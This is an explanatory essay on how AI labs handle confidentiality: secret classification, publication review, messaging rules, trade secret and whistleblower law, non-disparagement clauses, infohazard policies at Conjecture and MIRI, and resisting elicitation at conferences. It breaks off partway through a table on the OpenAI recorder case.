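Before Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices in October 2026, it had to decide what they could not see, and it published some of those restrictions. Most rules about what a lab's own employees may say are in contracts and handbooks that outsiders never read. The public examples come mainly from company announcements and spokespeople's explanations of dismissals.

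### What to mark confidential

A lab could grade information for its own staff the way Anthropic does for outside evaluators. The six METR employees can't see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Training methods and computing budgets fall into a middle group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "compute or training information" commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators but doesn't publish it.

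Broad categories are hard to apply because they can include both secret and public information. "Model architecture," for example, covers the number of times Astra repeats its layers, which OpenAI keeps secret, and the transformer, which anyone can look up. Companies and evaluators also disagree about what should be kept secret. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

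A rule that names the subject and the level of detail is more useful than one that makes everything confidential. A company worried about leaks may choose the blanket rule, but when trivial facts carry the same label as the learning rate, staff have to guess which ones matter. Lab A could instead let Mara say that she works on training data, but forbid her to say in what order her team uses the text or which orders failed. She would then have known at dinner that she was about to break a rule.

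A simpler rule would let staff discuss anything the company has published. But it doesn't cover staff opinions about other people's papers, and those opinions can reveal the result of a private experiment.

### Who may know

While OpenAI was developing o1, only certain vetted employees could discuss the project, and only in some parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. Such limits work only if nobody in the group tells outsiders. The press knew the project as Strawberry, and Reuters described an internal document about it two months before o1's release. Unless OpenAI introduced the restrictions after that, they didn't prevent the leak.

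A lab can put a rough price on telling one more person. Take one of Amodei's $100 million secrets, and suppose that each person who knows it has a 0.01% chance of disclosing it in any month. While few people know, one more adds an expected loss over the next year of about

0.0001 × 12 × $100 million = $120,000

If only one disclosure in ten reaches a rival who can use it, the expected loss is $12,000. Asking a colleague who might see why a training run keeps failing is easily worth that much. But at a rate of 0.1% a month, the expected loss is ten times higher, and nobody knows which rate is more accurate.

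The expected cost of telling one more person also depends on how many already know. If 2,000 people know, the secret already has a 91% chance of getting out within the year, so telling one more adds only about $11,000 instead of $120,000. Restricting access therefore does the most good early in a project. Once everyone in the building has heard about a method, keeping it from a new employee does little to protect it and makes her job harder.

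### What needs approval before it goes out

Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the *Financial Times*, which reported these rules in April 2025.

Delaying publication by six months gives a company a substantial head start. If better algorithms halve every eight months the computing power a model needs, they reduce it by about 40% in six months. A technique may therefore have lost some of its value by the time a rival reads about it, and its inventors still get to publish.

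DeepMind's publication review was meant to protect secrets, but it reportedly also blocked some papers that had little to do with the company's methods and might have hurt its image. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* adds that the work on OpenAI included a paper on a security vulnerability, which DeepMind staff feared would look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that it does publish such papers, after giving the affected company time to act, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers overall.

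ZDNet Korea also reports that the restrictions damaged some researchers' careers and that some left because of them. A researcher who leaves for a rival takes her knowledge of the delayed paper with her, along with everything else she has learned. Demis Hassabis, who was then running DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called "a shame" but "understandable".

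Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests one way to stop reviewers from overreaching. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. A lab could similarly require its internal reviewers to identify the sentence that reveals a secret, and let the researcher appeal to someone outside her team.

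Podcasts are harder to review than papers because nobody can edit a live conversation in advance. In January 2026 the engineer Sulaiman Ghori, who had been at xAI for less than a year, described life at the company on the podcast *Relentless*. He had left by the following week. The IBTimes UK headline *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* attributes his departure to the podcast, but that is an unconfirmed inference from the timing. A lab that wants to avoid such cases can agree on the subjects with the host beforehand, or ask to hear the recording before it comes out, though many hosts would refuse to share it.

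Staff post on social media too quickly and too often for anyone to approve each post, so the rule has to concern what posts say. OpenAI evidently tolerated some criticism. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Tomek Korbak posted while he was a safety researcher there that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A post like that embarrasses an employer but doesn't help a rival build anything. OpenAI dismissed Korbak in October 2026 and said the reason was his handling of sensitive information, not his opinions.

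Employees can also disclose information through the bets they place. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a spokesperson as saying that company policy bans the use of such information for personal gain. The ban also protects secrets. If the price of a bet on a launch this month jumps from 30 cents to 70, a rival watching the market can guess that somebody knows the date. OpenAI didn't reveal the employee's trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they moved any prices.

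### Which messaging tools to allow

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the company doesn't approve of staff using Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. A company has good reasons to prefer its own messaging system, where it can close a former employee's account and, if a secret gets out, check who sent what to whom.

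Korbak told the *Journal* that people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". That is reasonable, because a thief can use the same archive as an investigator. In late October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of its models, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic account records. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by DT Next, describes bugs that let independent researchers read OpenAI employees' internal communications.

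Disappearing messages limit what a hacker can steal, but they also leave an innocent employee with no record of her messages to use in her defense if her employer accuses her of leaking.

A ban on apps like Signal is most likely to fail if staff have no convenient alternative, because safety researchers need some way to talk to the people they work with at other organisations. Even a good alternative may not be enough, since Korbak wrote to the same outside researcher on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. Friends will keep using the apps they already use. A more realistic rule would probably let them arrange dinner there but require them to discuss unreleased models only on the company's system.

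### What happens after a breach

In February 2025 Meta dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. A spokesperson told Quartz that leaking internal information was against Meta's policies "no matter the intent" and that the company expected more dismissals. *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reports that internal memos and recordings of internal meetings had recently reached the press.

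A rule like that is hard to misunderstand. But Meta didn't disclose what the 20 had leaked or to whom, so outsiders can't tell whether any of it was a research insight. If their former colleagues knew no more than outsiders did, they could see that the penalty was severe but couldn't tell which conversations would lead to it.

OpenAI says it takes intent into account. In October 2026 its research leaders wrote that they would "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They were defending dismissals that the fired researchers disputed, so the statement is better evidence of the policy OpenAI wants than of how it treats staff.

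Staff are more likely to report a slip if the lab forgives honest mistakes. Suppose Mara realises the next morning that she shouldn't have told her housemates about the mathematics. If Lab A is forgiving, she can tell her manager, who can ask the housemates to keep it to themselves and warn the team that the secret may be out. If Lab A dismisses people regardless of intent, she probably won't tell the lab, and neither will her housemates. A lab can be lenient towards people who report their own slips and still dismiss those who sell secrets or lie about what they disclosed.

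### What trade secret law asks of a company

Companies also need confidentiality rules for legal reasons. Under the US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Most states have similar laws based on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. According to the official commentary on that act, protection can extend to research proving that a process doesn't work, so an AI lab could claim its failed experiments as trade secrets too.

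A *confidentiality agreement*, in which an employee promises not to disclose certain information, is one of the most common measures. Limits on access and reminders to departing staff also count. Courts don't expect these measures to be perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had let outside suppliers keep drawings of its parts. A trial judge ruled that the company had been too careless to have a case. An appeals court disagreed, reasoning that extra precautions cost money and slow work, so whether a company has done enough usually depends on the facts.

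A company therefore doesn't normally lose its claim because one employee was indiscreet. Mara broke her promise to Lab A, and almost nobody outside knows the secret yet. An authorised disclosure is more dangerous, because an owner who tells a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A chief executive who explains the method to party guests could do more legal damage than Mara did.

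Habitual loose talk can also weaken a company's legal claim to its secrets. Suppose Lab A sues an engineer who copied files describing a method before joining Lab B. The defence lawyers will ask what Lab A did about employees who discussed the same method at parties. If managers knew and never objected, a court may conclude that Lab A didn't take reasonable measures to keep the method secret, and Lab A could lose its claim over the files as well.

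Even if its secret is valid, Lab A would have to show that Lab B acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. An engineer who hears an exact setting from a friend at Lab A has good reason to suspect that the friend shouldn't have told her. But Lab B may discover the same method independently, or work it out from a product it obtained lawfully. Dated records of its own tests would then be a strong defence.

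The steel companies' approach also has a legal drawback. A lab that lets its engineers trade a piece of know-how has consented to the disclosure, and will struggle to claim later that the recipient stole it. This hardly matters for a software fix that anyone could find in a few days, but it is a good reason not to let individual engineers decide whether to share the next training method.

### What a company cannot forbid

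American courts don't let an employer claim the general skill, knowledge and experience that someone gained at work, even if the employer paid for the training. When Mara moves to Lab C, she can use her sense of when a training run is about to fail, but she can't pass on the 6% figure. The idea that difficult text may work better late in training is somewhere in between, and lawyers could easily disagree about it.

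A company can't solve this problem by calling everything confidential in its contracts. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that they would have kept a former employee from working in his field at all. AI labs in California can't copy contracts like that one from trading firms, which Aschenbrenner presented as a model for AI labs.

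Other laws protect particular kinds of speech.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, in a union or not, but not supervisors | Pay and working conditions, when they act together or on behalf of colleagues | Colleagues, unions and often the press |
| California Labor Code, sections 232 and 232.5 | Employees in California | Their pay and working conditions | Anyone |
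| Immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A trade secret, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| California's SB 53 | Staff at frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | State and federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |

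A rule that staff may not discuss "anything about work" is therefore too broad. It would stop engineers from comparing salaries or complaining together about 80-hour weeks. The California sections on pay and working conditions don't entitle anyone to reveal a trade secret, so a lab can still protect its training methods with a narrower rule.

The federal immunity matters most to someone who can't report a crime without revealing a secret. Employers have to mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from an employee it failed to notify.

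SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some dangers that may not break any other law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give employees covered by the law an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and send monthly updates on their response.

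SB 53 doesn't protect someone who takes the same concern to a journalist, a friend at another lab or an outside evaluator. If the source of the Astra story was an employee, SB 53 gave that person no right to talk to The Information. The law also may not cover an engineer who works on training data and has no responsibility for risk, though other whistleblower laws might protect her if she reports a violation to the authorities.

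### Promises never to criticise

A *non-disparagement clause* forbids someone to criticise a company, whether or not the criticism reveals anything secret. It would forbid Mara to call Lab A's managers reckless, but not to disclose a secret method. Such a clause protects the company's reputation but does little to prevent leaks.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

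Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the terms closely. OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released former employees from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

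That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism related to risk and to let employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected.

A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned as a senior research scientist, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in Britain in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Other staff found the same clause in their contracts.

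Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a public-interest report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a researcher may not know that, or may not want to test it in court. One employee told the *Washington Post* that the clause's purpose was to "basically intimidate people" if the company couldn't enforce it.

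A Google executive said the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google removed the restriction on criticism after employment from new contracts. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, current staff wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. Their request is reasonable because a future executive could reverse the promise not to enforce it.

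### Open research inside a closed company

A lab that restricts what its researchers tell outsiders must also decide how freely they may talk to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone who could access the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, called a monorepo, and much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub. The amount of dense code may once have deterred intruders, but they can now use an AI agent to search it.

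Even before ChatGPT came out, some staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. In 2023 Aschenbrenner titled an internal memo on the subject "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

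OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. That is consistent with the restrictions around o1, since a company can restrict a few projects and leave the rest open. OpenAI also confirmed that it had restricted access to sensitive research documents. A person familiar with the matter said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto it.

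The five people described what employees could see, and Reuters didn't report that any of them had passed a secret to a rival in conversation. Some of the critics had also lost an argument with management, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Still, OpenAI's decision to tighten access suggests it thought the critics were at least partly right.

Open discussion inside a lab has benefits that are just as hard to measure. A researcher who can read about another team's failed experiment doesn't have to repeat it, and someone from an unrelated project may spot the mistake. Strict internal secrecy would remove some of these benefits, and would probably drive away some researchers, who could take what they know to a competitor. Hiring spreads much more knowledge than a remark at a party, so a rule that prevents ten indiscreet conversations but causes one resignation could easily do more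 harm than good.

A company should keep a short list of secrets, strictly limit who may know them, and let staff discuss everything else fairly freely inside the company. The list should probably include exact settings and methods for models the lab hasn't released. Each item also needs an expiry date, as DeepMind's papers have under its six-month publication delay. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, because engineers who find methods on it that became public last year will soon stop consulting it.

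## Keeping confidences among friends and at conferences

Even with a list of secrets, Mara has to decide what to say when a friend from Lab B asks about something on it. Most researchers have to improvise, and few have written down how they do it. Much of the public advice comes from people who work on AI safety, some of whom fear that a powerful new training method could do harm no matter who has it. They call such information an *infohazard*.

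The most practical advice is in the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. It lists awkward situations that staff might face and suggests a response to each.

### Answering without giving anything away

In one of these situations, a researcher from another organisation asks a Conjecture employee at a conference what everyone at Conjecture is working on. Conjecture suggests talking about the public projects. The employee may add that there are other projects that staff don't discuss, even if he isn't on any of them, because if only people with secrets said this, the remark would identify them.

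It is hard to tell how often people deliberately keep to public information. Guests at the dinner Liu described disagreed about how customers would use a new AI chip. They argued from what they remembered of its maker's marketing and talks, but they may not have known anything more.

There is better evidence that some people refuse openly. Conjecture's staff aren't supposed to volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they are supposed to say that they are following a policy and explain why. Raemon's *Can you keep this confidential?*, a talk on the forum LessWrong, is a first-hand account by someone who has been told secrets. He tells people that he has leaked at least one important piece of private information in the past few years, and asks them not to assume he is keeping anything private unless he has said so.

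Such frankness is probably rare. A comment in *The right answer to "Can you keep a secret?"* claims that everyone knows the right answer is "yes", whatever their actual policy. Raemon's follow-up question, "How do you know?", is harder to answer just to be polite.

It takes more skill to avoid a silence that reveals you have a secret. In the discussion of Raemon's talk, another forum member pointed out that the existence of a secret is a big part of the secret. Conjecture therefore advises staff to usually talk about other work, and only sometimes refuse outright. Raemon knows at least two people who keep public and private facts in separate mental models and speak from only one, but he hasn't managed to do this himself.

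Warning a stranger can also give a secret away. If a Conjecture employee hears someone at a conference openly discussing an idea close to a secret project, asking him to stop would show that the idea matters. Conjecture suggests that she talk to him only if she is confident she won't reveal anything.

Conjecture also tells staff not to brag about secret work, "especially to romantic interests". An employee may trust his partner, but if he tells her, his colleagues have to trust her too, and if they do the same, he has to trust their partners. If he thinks she should know, he can ask his team to add her to the project's list.

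A couple at rival labs would have to agree on limits, such as taking work calls in another room and never asking how a training run went. Researchers from rival labs have shared houses, but the published accounts don't describe such agreements, so we don't know how common they are.

### When a friend asks whether it worked

Mara's friend Jonas works at Lab B. Over coffee he brings up a published method that is supposed to make training cheaper, and asks whether it worked when Lab A tried it. Before she answers, he thinks there is a 30% chance that it did.

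If she says yes, he learns that Lab A tried the method and that it works on a large model. Conjecture's policy treats such an answer as a leak even though the method is public, because it draws attention to an idea others may have overlooked. If she says no, she saves Lab B a failed experiment.

A refusal can be almost as revealing. Suppose Mara likes to warn her friends about methods that waste their time. She refuses to answer 90% of the time when a method worked, but only 20% of the time when it failed. Once she has refused, Jonas should put the chance that it worked at

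(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

She has told him nothing, and his estimate has more than doubled.

If Mara never comments on unpublished work, whether or not it succeeded, his estimate stays at 30%. If she lapses and warns him about one failed method in ten, a refusal raises his estimate only to about 32%. She has to refuse even when the answer is boring, start before she has anything to hide, and refuse at the same speed and with the same expression each time.

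Under this policy, she can't save Jonas from a dead end, and he may stop helping her. But the French chefs were more willing to confide in colleagues they expected to keep a confidence, so a reputation for discretion might help her too.

Conjecture's advice on a similar conversation is less even-handed. If someone at a coffee break describes an idea related to a secret project, a Conjecture employee mustn't discuss it, even if the two may never meet again, but can find out how far the other person has got. Friends would soon notice that they were sharing information and getting none back.

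### Talk at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, began in 1987 as an academic event. More than 20,000 researchers attended in San Diego in December 2025. In *Nobody is talking about a bubble*, Hemmadi (2025) reports that the hallway talk was about how AI systems work and how to improve them.

The newsletter Sources' *Google's rise, RL mania, and a party boat* asked attendees what people had been discussing. Brian Wilt, head of data at the self-driving car company Waymo, said the main topic among his friends was how much research, "likely unpublished", was happening inside frontier labs compared with universities. They were talking about the existence of secrets, and may not have known any of them. Nathan Lambert said the talk about which labs were ahead felt like recent San Francisco gossip that had travelled to San Diego. Evgenii Nikishin of OpenAI mentioned continual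 learning, then said he didn't know how many advances the next year would bring. The attendees were answering a journalist, most of them under their own names, so they may have said more in private.

Lambert recalled that people at the previous year's conference had been obsessed with reinforcement learning and reasoning. DeepSeek hadn't yet published its training recipe, so most of them could only guess how OpenAI had trained o1.

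The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that researchers who make AI more capable had "zero problem" sharing their work, and that most industry labs had apparently rewarded sharing in promotion decisions until recently. Together these accounts suggest that conference talk has become less open, but none of the attendees compared what the same people would say before and after their labs stopped publishing.

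Some of the talk has also moved to private events. Lambert helped organise a cruise for 200 invited researchers, investors and other AI personalities, which he said offered "free conversation". A trading firm took a very small group of researchers to a three-star restaurant. At the conference, an attendee wrote in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), frontier labs were among the exhibitors and the focus on recruitment was surprising. Recruitment gives people a reason to say more than they should, because candidates want to show what they can do and recruiters want to make the work sound exciting.

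### What the Chatham House Rule protects

Organisers of smaller meetings often ask for the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that adopted it in 1927. According to Chatham House, participants "are free to use the information received", but may not reveal who said it, who else was there, or where any of them work. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from an American research institute, summarises the rule as keeping the people confidential but not what they said.

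The Rule helps an official criticise her own government's policy without seeing her name in the newspaper, but it doesn't help a lab keep a training method secret. If Mara explains the order of the text at a workshop under the Rule, an engineer from Lab B can test it the next morning and tell his whole team, as long as he doesn't reveal where he heard it. The Rule would also make the leak harder for Lab A to trace, and Mara would still be bound by her promise to her employer.

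It also doesn't always hide the speaker. If people know that only one lab has trained a model of a certain size, a remark about problems at that size identifies the lab.

Chatham House sometimes holds meetings "off the record" when its Rule isn't strict enough. People understand that phrase in different ways, so an organiser who wants to protect the content should say plainly that nobody may use or repeat it.

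### Group chats

At dinner, Mara can see who is at the table, but in a group chat with 60 members she may not recognise half the names. In some apps, a person who joins next month can read what she wrote today. Any member can forward her message, usually with her name attached.

A written message can reveal more as time passes. If a researcher complains in a group chat in March that "the last 6% was a nightmare", nobody outside her team will know what she means. When a paper on the order of training text comes out in June, anyone in the chat can search for the message and work out what she meant. A guest who heard the same complaint at dinner would probably have forgotten it by then.

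Conjecture treats anything in a public channel on the chat platform Discord as published. It allows staff to discuss restricted work in writing only in small, protected groups where they know who is reading, and prefers that they discuss it aloud. It also warns that a Google document can keep deleted text in its editing history. This is one company's advice, and there is little public evidence about how researchers behave in their own chats. Disappearing messages leave less of a record, but an employer may hold their use against someone it suspects of leaking.

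### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced a policy much stricter than discretion among friends. Most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

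Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, gave several reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would help people build safe AI, and nobody could predict whether the same concepts would also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole lines of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that ideas would be shared outside the group only after a tedious process and with everyone's support. MIRI could decide later whether to share a result with the public, with other closed research groups or with nobody.

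Soares also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the main project had "largely failed" and that he didn't know whether MIRI had executed it badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He didn't blame secrecy. More outside criticism might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner, but outsiders can't judge that because MIRI never published the details. Most of its other research was still nondisclosed by default then.

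By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach, which it had set aside in 2018. In a 2025 discussion, a MIRI employee said the research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's policy was easier to apply because it sorted whole projects, not individual ideas, into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How a project leaves this level |
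|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, which can include other organisations | Everyone on the project agrees to publish, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | It can't, in practice |

Connor Leahy, who ran the company, was the coordinator. He had access to every secret and private project and could veto anyone the team wanted to add. Any employee could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. He also judged whether a leak was deliberate, which meant dismissal, or accidental, which usually didn't. Anyone who let a secret slip was supposed to tell him and the project leader before going back to the listeners. This rule is sensible because asking people to forget a remark shows them which remark mattered.

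Conjecture limited who knew its secrets, even within the company, because secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. It also considered how secrecy would feel to its staff, many of whom were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues. Someone who couldn't talk about work with friends might become lonely and more likely to break the rules. Conjecture considered making sure nobody worked only on secret projects, or letting people tell a trusted friend the outline of a project but not the details.

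The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website is still dated July 2022, although the company had planned to review the policy every quarter. Staff may have been using a newer version internally, or no policy at all.

### Whom secrecy leaves out

Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, came to think that norms like these usually did more harm than good. He had often heard people describe an idea as dangerously powerful, and later found that it had been in the published literature for years with mixed results. They hadn't checked the literature, partly because they thought they shouldn't pursue the idea, and nobody else could check because they wouldn't reveal it. Knowing secrets also became a sign of status. Conjecture had declared that it shouldn't be, but saying so may not change much. Millidge doesn't name the organisations where he saw this.

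He also argued that a small trusted circle can't replace open discussion, because most progress comes from people nobody would have thought to include. If knowledge of later advances in machine learning had been limited to the experts of 2012, almost everyone who has contributed since then would have been shut out.

His point about untested ideas applies less to frontier labs, which can try an idea on a real model and have plenty of colleagues to criticise it. His point about access probably applies more. In the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that listeners would be shocked by how much he had learned about the field just from talking with his two guests, who were good friends. Few students have friends like that. *My Experience at NeurIPS 2025 as an Undergrad* describes people losing interest when they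 learned that the writer wasn't from a famous lab. That complaint is more about prestige than secrecy, because these people were ignoring his ideas rather than hiding their own.

One reply is that conferences still bring newcomers and leading researchers together. The Laude Institute ran an open lounge at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego where, by its own account, first-year doctoral students sat beside winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But this example leaves out newcomers who couldn't get to the conference.

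A better reply is that outsiders gain nothing from secrets that pass between friends. If Mara answers Jonas's question but not a student's, the student is worse off than if she had refused them both, because he now has to compete with someone who knows the answer. A rule of never commenting treats both alike, whereas Conjecture's private level lets favoured groups hear what everyone else can't.

Even Millidge would keep some ideas secret, but only when there is strong evidence that an idea makes AI substantially more capable, works at scale and isn't already known, and no reason to think it would help safety. Once an idea stops meeting a lab's own test for secrecy, the lab should publish it. If the lab only tells staff they may discuss the idea, their friends will hear about it long before anyone else does.

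## Recognising people who gather information on purpose

Jonas asked Mara whether a method had worked because he was curious and his own lab could use the answer. A stranger at the next conference might ask her the same question because somebody is paying him to find out. The question would sound the same to Mara, but the stranger would have chosen her before they met and would probably approach her again.

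### What a collector can do with small answers

A collector starts with something he wants to know and looks for people who know part of it, whereas a gossip takes whatever comes up. Suppose a collector wants to learn which of 1,000 possible training arrangements Lab A uses. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten answers are enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). If the answers come from ten employees, each has revealed one small fact, and none of them would remember it as a leak. Real answers are vaguer and some are wrong, so he would need more than ten, but he can check one person's answer against another's.

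He can also ask again. If Mara deflects a question 95% of the time, someone who asks once has a 5% chance of an answer. Someone who finds 14 occasions to ask has about an even chance:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Mara may well notice before the fourteenth time, of course.

The estimate that only one disclosure in ten reaches a rival who understands it is based on people talking to whoever happens to be there. A collector makes sure that the right listener is there, so the estimate is too low for a lab that someone is targeting.

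### Official advice on elicitation

People who might face elicitation, which is questioning disguised as small talk, can read advice from the FBI, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), and Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of the security service MI5.

According to the FBI's brochure on elicitation, the technique exploits ordinary good manners. People want to be helpful and to seem well informed, they like to correct mistakes, and they underestimate the value of what they know. Researchers may be especially prone to correcting mistakes, since it is part of their job. At the dinner Liu described, guests quickly told someone that his account of DeepSeek's memory-saving method was wrong. The method was public, so the correction did no harm, but a mistake about an unpublished method would be just as tempting to correct.

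The NPSA's campaign *Think Before You Link* covers approaches on professional networking sites, where a supposed recruiter offers flattering, well-paid work for a company that is hard to check. The NCSC warned technology start-ups in 2024 about investors who ask for sensitive data before committing any money. The warning signs below draw on this advice. The innocent explanations do not come from it, but anyone who works in AI will recognise them.

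| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A new acquaintance keeps returning to one unreleased project | He works on the same problem |
| He shares a confidence and seems to expect one back | Engineers trade favours this way |
| A recruiter flatters her, is vague about the employer and wants a quick reply | AI recruiters often behave like this |
| An investor wants technical details before making an offer | He doesn't want to waste his money |
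| A contact asks who works on what, and when they are in the office | He is thinking of applying for a job there |

None of these signs identifies a collector, and most people who show one are probably harmless. Mara doesn't have to decide who is a collector. The FBI suggests pointing the person to public information, changing the subject, asking why they want to know, or saying that she can't discuss the matter. These responses work equally well whether the person is a spy or a friend. The FBI also suggests saying "I don't know", but that is risky for someone whose name is on the project. Mara's rule of never commenting on unpublished work is easier to follow, and she can apply it without accusing anyone.

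Officials also ask people to report suspicious approaches to their employer's security staff. One odd question means little, but if four people on the same team report the same question from the same man, Lab A can combine their reports and see a pattern. A useful report describes what he asked and how often. Staff will report an approach only if they won't lose their jobs for admitting that they answered part of the question.

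In 2023 the head of MI5 said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The figure doesn't show how many of them gave anything away.

### The forum at OpenAI

A collector who can read what staff write to one another does not need to draw them into conversation. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 took details about GPT-4, according to the Reuters report that NDTV carried. OpenAI said he had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, but researchers had been discussing their latest technology in a forum that employees could read.

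Two people told the *New York Times*, in a report that the Star-Advertiser reprinted, that OpenAI's executives told the board about the hack but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. The incident also prompted Aschenbrenner's warnings to the board about China. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, but OpenAI hasn't published an investigation that confirms this. Nobody has publicly shown that a rival received the details.

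### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October, and the company dismissed him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

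Officials' public remarks went well beyond the charge. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and spoke of a serious threat to national security. The table shows the status of the main allegations in late November.

| Allegation | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
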